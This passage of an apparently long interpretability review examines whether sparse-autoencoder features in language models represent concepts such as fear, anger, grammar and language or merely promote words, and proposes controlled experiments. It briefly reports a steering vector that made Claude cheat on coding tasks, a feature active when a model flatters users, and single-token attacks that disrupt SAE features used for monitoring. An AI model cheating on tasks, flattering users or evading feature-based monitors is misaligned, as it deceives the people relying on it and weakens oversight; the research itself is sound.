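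The choice of features probably explains more of the disagreement than how natural the script is, because the selection rules exclude almost all the behavior expected of a concept feature. Computing the overlap of all active features for romanized Hindi would help settle this, as would applying the selection rules to Serbian in both scripts.

Verma and colleagues present their result as a limit on how far models abstract from writing. They also found low overlap in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, although these models could translate romanized text fairly well. If a model can translate text in two spellings but has different language features for each, this ability must depend on something else, and features of the kind Karne studied are an obvious candidate. So the low overlap is compatible with shared concepts, and Verma and colleagues acknowledge that language-neutral components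 exist alongside the script-specific ones.

### What features for Spanish respond to

In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) studied language-specific features in two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each feature by its average strength in one language minus its average strength in nine others, using translations of the same sentences. For most languages, a single feature scored far higher than the rest.

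To test whether these features only detect the tokens of their language, the researchers took sentences that ended in a noun and replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. The Spanish feature of Gemma 2 2B was only weakly active on a French or Korean noun by itself. When the noun came at the end of a Spanish sentence, the feature became more active, though less active than on a Spanish noun. The Spanish sentence also made the French feature less active on the French noun. Both changes were larger in deeper layers.

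A feature that only detected Spanish tokens would not have been affected by the sentence before the noun. The result fits equally well with a feature that represents the language of the text, as Deng and colleagues suggest, and with one that promotes Spanish words, since a Spanish sentence with one French noun in it will most likely continue in Spanish.

Removing the two highest-scoring features for a language made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and hardly affected the others. To remove a feature, the researchers subtracted the part of the activation x that points along the feature's direction d, scaled to length 1:

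x′ = x − (d · x) d

Removing two French features together sometimes did more damage than the two separate removals combined, so the features seem partly able to substitute for each other. In six layers, the second French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, and removing it made the model's Spanish noticeably worse.

The ablation shows that the model uses these directions to predict the next token, but not whether they raise the logits of French words directly or signal to later layers that the text is in French. Verma and colleagues intervened on neurons that they had selected for Hindi in its own script but not for romanized Hindi. When they set these neurons to their average values on English text, Llama-3.2-1B's output switched to fluent English.

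### Which tokens a shared feature promotes

Overlap is calculated from when features fire, without using the directions they write along. Suppose two features fire on angry sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. One writes along a direction that raises the logit of the English word "angry", and the other along a direction that later layers use to determine how a character behaves. Both would raise the overlap between translations by the same amount. The first kind of feature is plausible, because several of Presa and de Oliveira's emotion features made Gemma produce English emotion words after a French or German prompt.

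A high overlap counts against the idea that most features detect particular words in the input. It doesn't rule out features that respond to a family of words, such as "furious", "angry" and their Russian and Serbian equivalents. The sentences from FLORES+ mostly name what they are about, so features of this kind would also produce a high overlap in Karne's test. Translations of Keeman's scenes, which convey an emotion without naming it, would be a harder test.

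Interventions are needed to learn how features affect the output, and Brinkmann and colleagues did some for grammar. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. For each of up to 23 languages, they trained classifiers to read properties such as number, gender and tense from the model's activations, then found the 32 features that influenced each classifier most. The sets of features for the same property in different languages had a Jaccard overlap of up to 0.5. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The average overlap between sets for different properties was only about 0.14, so features that influence every classifier don't explain all the sharing between languages.

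Removing all the features that at least two languages shared reduced the Llama classifiers' average accuracy to 61%, not far above chance. Removing only the quarter of these features that most languages shared reduced it to 64%, so a fairly small group accounts for most of the drop. This experiment tests what the classifiers rely on, but the model itself might use other features.

In their translation experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues chose one shared feature for each grammatical property and changed its strength while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Turning up the plural feature could make the model write plural verb forms in different languages. These forms are different tokens in French and German, so direct promotion of one fixed list of words explains the result poorly. Later layers seem to combine the plural feature with the verb and the language to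 produce the right form. Grammatical properties that the researchers didn't target mostly stayed the same.

The researchers also used the classifiers to test whether an intervention had worked, but they applied them to the finished translations in a new run without any intervention, so the text itself must have changed. Success varied considerably between properties, and some often needed more than one feature. The researchers had to adjust the strength for each property and language, often to values far above those in normal text, and some translations broke down.

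Shared features might also explain why training can carry over between languages. Brinkmann and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Li, Yong and Bach that trained a model to be less toxic in one language and found it became less toxic in others. Grammatical properties are much simpler than toxicity or anger, though, because each language has a small set of forms for them and the right one is easy to check. Even for grammar, Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a classifier had no similar effect on the model's writing.

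## Why concept and vocabulary are hard to separate

Training adjusts a language model to predict the next token. In an angry scene, words such as "furious" and "slammed" are more likely than usual, so a model that represents the anger can predict the text better by raising the probability of those words. An anger detector that never affected any prediction would not reduce the training loss. The fact that a feature promotes "angry" is therefore no evidence against its encoding anger, since a useful anger feature should do both.

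Training models to predict the next token may even be why they represent concepts as directions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, reports an argument that this training, combined with a bias in the usual method of adjusting the weights, pushes models towards such representations.

### Concept directions on the input side and the output side

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out mathematically how detecting a concept relates to promoting its words. They treat a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same, such as whether the output is about a man or a woman. Pairs of words that differ only in this respect, such as "king" and "queen", specify the concept. It can then have two directions:

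- The output-side direction is the one that the differences between unembedding columns share, such as the column for "queen" minus the column for "king".
- The input-side direction is the one that the differences between final-layer activations share, for pairs of texts that change the odds of this concept and no other. "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," are such a pair.

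The output-side direction works as a probe. A token's logit is the product of the activation and the token's column, so

log(P(queen) / P(king)) = activation · (queen column − king column)

Adding the input-side direction to an activation steers the model toward female words without changing unrelated choices, such as the choice between English and French.

A made-up example with four words shows why the two directions can differ. Here (1, 0) leads from male to female words, and (1, 1) leads from English to French:

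| Word | Unembedding column | Logit change after adding (1, 0) | Logit change after adding (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| roi | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| reine | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

Adding the output-side direction, (1, 0), promotes female words but also French ones. Adding (1, −1) promotes "queen" and "reine" equally and doesn't affect the language, so it is the input-side direction.

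To get from one to the other, Park and colleagues define what they call a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. They prove that it converts each output-side direction into the matching input-side one, and they estimate it from the vocabulary:

input-side direction ∝ Cov⁻¹ × output-side direction

Cov describes how the unembedding columns vary across the vocabulary. For the four words above, Cov⁻¹ has the rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (4, −4), which points the same way as (1, −1).

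Park and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, gender and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words pointed in a common direction much more than the differences between randomly paired words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. When they added the female direction after "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word. At the highest strength, "lady", "woman" and "women" were also in the top five, and "king" had dropped out.

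The theorem needs strong assumptions. The concept must have two values, and the next word must reveal which one applies. There must be enough independent concepts to span the space, which means thousands in a real model. To estimate the inner product from the vocabulary, Park and colleagues also assume that independent concepts are uncorrelated across randomly chosen words, and they pick one of many inner products that would satisfy their conditions. The results cover only the final layer, whereas most features in current research come from earlier ones. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) later extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal.

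Some of the supporting evidence may also be weaker than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the perpendicular directions the theory predicts appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't.

For anger, the theorem's most important assumption is that the next word reveals the concept. If word pairs such as "calm" and "angry" define anger, an input-side direction for anger by definition makes "angry" more likely relative to "calm". The theorem then explains why a direction that steers towards anger also promotes words for anger, but it can't show whether the model represents anger in any further sense.

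### Could a concept be only a disposition to promote words?

The log-odds formula holds whatever the next word is. In Keeman's college-fund scene, the next word might be "then", but the model still assigns odds to "angry" relative to "calm". One could conclude that the model's concept of anger is only a disposition to favour certain tokens across many contexts. On this deflationary view, there is no difference between a feature encoding anger and promoting anger words.

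Several results are hard to explain if a feature encodes a fixed list of tokens to promote. Replacing "Texas" features with "California" features made Claude answer "Sacramento", a word that a list for "California" would not need to put first. The "desperate" vector made Claude cheat on coding tasks, sometimes in composed and methodical language. Hoang and colleagues found that hardly any feature changed the logits in the same way each time they removed it, though their strict measure could have missed a small, reliable effect on a few words.

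A defender of the token view could reply that the list of promoted tokens depends on the context. The "California" features would then be a disposition to write "Sacramento" when the question is about capitals, "California" when it is about states, and a particular letter when the answer is multiple choice. This version is almost impossible to refute, because a language model acts on the outside world only through tokens. But its defender has to explain why these tokens belong together. They share no spelling, grammar or position in the vocabulary, and the obvious way to predict the next item on the list is to ask what is true of California. This makes the disposition hard to distinguish from a representation of California.

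The view also doesn't explain what activates a feature, so it would need a separate explanation for features that respond to the same content in paraphrases and translations.

Some evidence favours a moderate version. When Gurnee and colleagues split concept directions into a word-promoting part and a remainder, swapping the word-promoting part changed the answers to two-step questions far more often than swapping the remainder. So the part of a concept direction that the model uses for reasoning overlaps heavily with the part that makes it more likely to say the word.

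Under Chalmers's two principles, what a feature represents depends on the information it carries and how the model uses it. Angry scenes and angry words usually occur together in training text, so information alone isn't enough to determine which of them a feature represents. The deflationary view, which treats a feature as a word list, accounts for only part of its use, the effect on certain tokens.

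Chalmers also mentions a condition, proposed by Harding, that a representation must be able to be wrong. An anger representation that becomes active in a calm scene is wrong about the scene, while a disposition to write "angry" is neither true nor false of it. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up made the model talk obsessively about the bridge. The feature also responds to other bridges. These responses are errors if the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge, but correct if it represents famous bridges in general. A list of the words the feature promotes wouldn't show which of the two it represents.

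Even a feature that passes these tests may not represent a concept. Another feature in the same model is active when the model flatters the user. Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without having a concept of sycophancy, so this feature may correspond to a behaviour rather than to something the model represents. A feature that is active whenever a model writes angrily could likewise correspond to its manner of writing.

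Chalmers finds it tricky to say whether a language model's states are mainly about words or also about the world, but he thinks such models can represent at least the structure of the world outside language. If so, a feature could be about angry people even though the model has learned only from text.

### Changing one token

If a feature tracks a concept, small changes in wording should leave it mostly unaffected. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested this on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They replaced one token in a short prompt, or added one at the end, and used the model's gradients to find the token that would disturb the SAE features most.

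Li and colleagues found that a single-token change to harmful instructions given to Gemma 2 9B reduced the overlap between the most active features before and after the change to about 20% to 30%. In another test, a single-token change nearly doubled the overlap with the features most active on an unrelated prompt. They could also switch off about 90% of the individual features they targeted.

The model's own activations seemed to change much less. Linear probes trained on them could still detect harmful prompts, business headlines, positive reviews and texts about art. The share of prompts in which the probes missed the concept rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that SAE features may be unsuitable for monitoring without further processing. This comparison favours the probes, though, because they tested for broad categories while many SAE features are narrow.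 A headline can still be about business after a change that removes the particular company or event a feature responded to.

A gentler test replaced one word with a synonym. Only 66% to 73% of the most active features stayed the same, but none of the features that Li and colleagues had selected switched on or off. Some of the change in the most active features is expected from a dictionary that contains both word and concept features, because a feature for a particular word should change when the word does.

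Li and colleagues assume that the number of changed tokens reasonably measures how much the meaning has changed. This assumption often fails when only one word changes. Adding "not" to "She was afraid" changes one token but reverses the meaning, so a good fear feature's activation should change a lot.

They added "The previous sentence is about" to each prompt to bring out its meaning, because the residual stream also contains information about the next token. But after this phrase, the most likely next token is a word for the sentence's topic, so a feature that encodes the topic and a feature that promotes the word for it would both be active where they read the activations.

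### A two-by-two test for fear

To separate fear from fear words on the input side, researchers can vary the two independently:

| | Fear words present | Fear words absent |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is afraid | She was terrified when the footsteps stopped outside her door. | The footsteps stopped outside her door. She held her breath and slid her phone under the pillow to hide its light. |
| Nobody is afraid | She wasn't afraid of the footsteps outside her door. | The footsteps stopped outside her door. She put down her phone and got up to collect the parcel. |

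The lower left cell needs several kinds of text because each reveals a different type of feature that could be mistaken for a fear feature. Negated sentences reveal features that respond to the idea of fear whether or not anyone feels it. Quotations, such as "The teacher wrote 'afraid' on the board", reveal features that respond when a text mentions the word. Homographs, such as "panic" in the plant name "panic grass", reveal features that respond to the token alone. "I'm afraid the shop closes at six" is a milder case, where a fear word has become part of a polite phrase.

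Suppose that three features have these average strengths:

| Text | Fear | Fear words | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, with fear words | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Fear, without fear words | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Fear words, without fear | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An experiment that compares only "She was terrified" with a neutral sentence gives a difference of 8 for all three features. With all four cells, researchers can calculate the effects of meaning and words separately. The effect of meaning is the average difference that fear makes when the words are held constant. For the mixed feature, it is ((8 − 2) + (5 − 0)) / 2 = 5.5. The effect of the words is ((8 − 5) + (2 − 0)) / 2 = 2.5. For the pure fear feature, the effect of meaning is 8 and the effect of the words is 0. For the pure word feature, they are 0 and 8.

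Keeman's earlier study, *Whether, Not Which*, covers three of the four cells for eight emotions in six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It includes texts that name an emotion, scenes that convey one without naming it, and neutral scenes, but no texts that contain emotion words without conveying emotion. Probes distinguished emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly, even without emotion words. They were somewhat worse at identifying which emotion a scene conveyed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.93 and 0.99 without emotion words and almost exactly 1 with them.

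Probes trained on the scenes without emotion words also worked on texts with them, scoring 0.92 to 0.96. Probes trained on texts with emotion words scored 0.81 to 0.94 on the scenes without them. The two kinds of text therefore seem to share much of their representation, but the probes trained on texts with emotion words probably relied partly on those words.

Removing emotion words doesn't remove all the vocabulary that goes with an emotion. When Keeman checked the larger set of scenes, a simple word-counting program could still partly separate emotional scenes from neutral ones, because words such as "died" and "death" tended to appear only in the emotional ones. In the fear scene above, "held her breath" is a similar clue. Keeman reduces this problem by crossing emotions with situations.

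Even perfectly controlled input texts don't control for the words the model is about to write. After the scene with the hidden phone, "terrified" is a likely word even though it hasn't appeared, so a feature that prepares the model to write it may already be active. The problem is especially direct in *Whether, Not Which*, which asks the model to name the emotion and reads the activations just before the answer. A probe that identifies grief there may be detecting the model's preparation to write "grief". This is less likely for the distinction between emotional and neutral scenes, which the probes could already make in early layers.

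Researchers could reduce the problem by ending every text with the same unrelated words, such as "The capital of France is", and reading the activations there. The next token would be "Paris" whether or not anyone in the text was afraid. But a feature that tracked fear during the scene might be inactive by then, because fear no longer matters to the prediction.

### Controls on the output

The other approach is to steer with the feature but stop it from acting through fear words. The simplest way is to set the probability of those words to zero while the model generates text. If the feature only raises the logits of the blocked words, the other tokens keep their usual odds relative to one another, so the steered text should look just like text from an unsteered model with the same words blocked. Any consistent difference must come from something else the feature does.

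That "something else" may only be more vocabulary. A feature that promotes "terrified" probably also promotes "trembling" and "heartbeat", and the model can switch to another language to avoid the blocked words. Extending the list of blocked words would eventually rule out "hid" and "ran", which a writer needs to describe a frightened person. Some words also take several tokens, and blocking a word's first token blocks every other word that starts with that token. Keeman had human-written scenes checked against word lists and rewrote them where necessary, which is harder to do with text a model is generating. Presa and de Oliveira left the emotion words in their steered texts and counted them afterwards, so the judges could still rely on those words.

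A more precise control is to remove the part of the steering vector v that acts directly on the logits of fear words. If q₁, q₂ and so on are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together cover the unembedding columns of those words, the corrected vector is

v′ = v − (v · q₁) q₁ − (v · q₂) q₂ − …

By itself, v′ has no direct effect on the words' logits, apart from changes due to normalization. The operation is standard. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) uses it to remove a set of shared directions from a steering vector, recalculating the directions at each layer because they change from layer to layer. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) uses it to remove the direction for one behaviour from the vector for another. Neither paper removes a direction's effect on particular words.

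*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) comes closer to testing the role of vocabulary. It studies a vector that makes a model backtrack, or go back on a step in its reasoning. Using the logit lens, the paper found that the vector doesn't point noticeably towards words associated with backtracking, and concluded that it captures something more abstract. This is good evidence that the vector doesn't promote those words directly, but it comes from layer 10, and later layers could still use it to promote them.

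Removing the direct effect from a fear vector would leave the same gap. The toy anger feature writes along (2, 1), and the column for "angry" is (2, 0). Removing the direction of "angry" from the feature leaves (0, 1), which has no direct effect on the logit of "angry". But if a later block responds to (0, 1) by adding (3, 0), that logit still rises by 6. Something similar may have happened in *Behavioral Couplings*, where the corrected vector could still bring out the behaviour whose direction the researchers had removed.

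To close this gap, researchers could subtract the word directions from the residual stream at every layer and position, as *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* does with its shared directions. But this could remove the concept of fear along with the words for it, just as Gurnee and colleagues' ablations left the model almost unable to answer two-step questions. Under Park and colleagues' definition, a direction that doesn't favour fear words can't be a fear direction at all. If steering failed after the subtraction, the failure could mean either that the feature only promoted vocabulary or that the subtraction had removed the concept.

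Scoring choices instead of prose avoids this dilemma, because the words can stay in the model while the measured output contains none of them. Arditi and Chen's single-letter test works this way, as do Sofroniew and colleagues' activity choices and coding tasks. For fear, the prompt could describe footsteps outside a door and ask whether the character opens it (A) or stays still (B). A fear vector should make B more likely. If the building is on fire instead, the vector should make leaving more likely than staying. Swapping the letters would rule out a preference for "B", and using both scenes would rule out a preference for keeping still.

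Such choices are still only indirect evidence of fear. A cautious character might make the same ones, and so might a character who has been told that the person outside is dangerous but feels nothing about it. Adding choices that a frightened character and a cautious one would make differently, such as whether to run from a harmless noise, would help distinguish fear from caution. An answer without fear words also doesn't show that the model reached it without using those words internally. A model could use the direction for "afraid" to choose between A and B, just as Claude used the direction for "spider" to give a number of legs.
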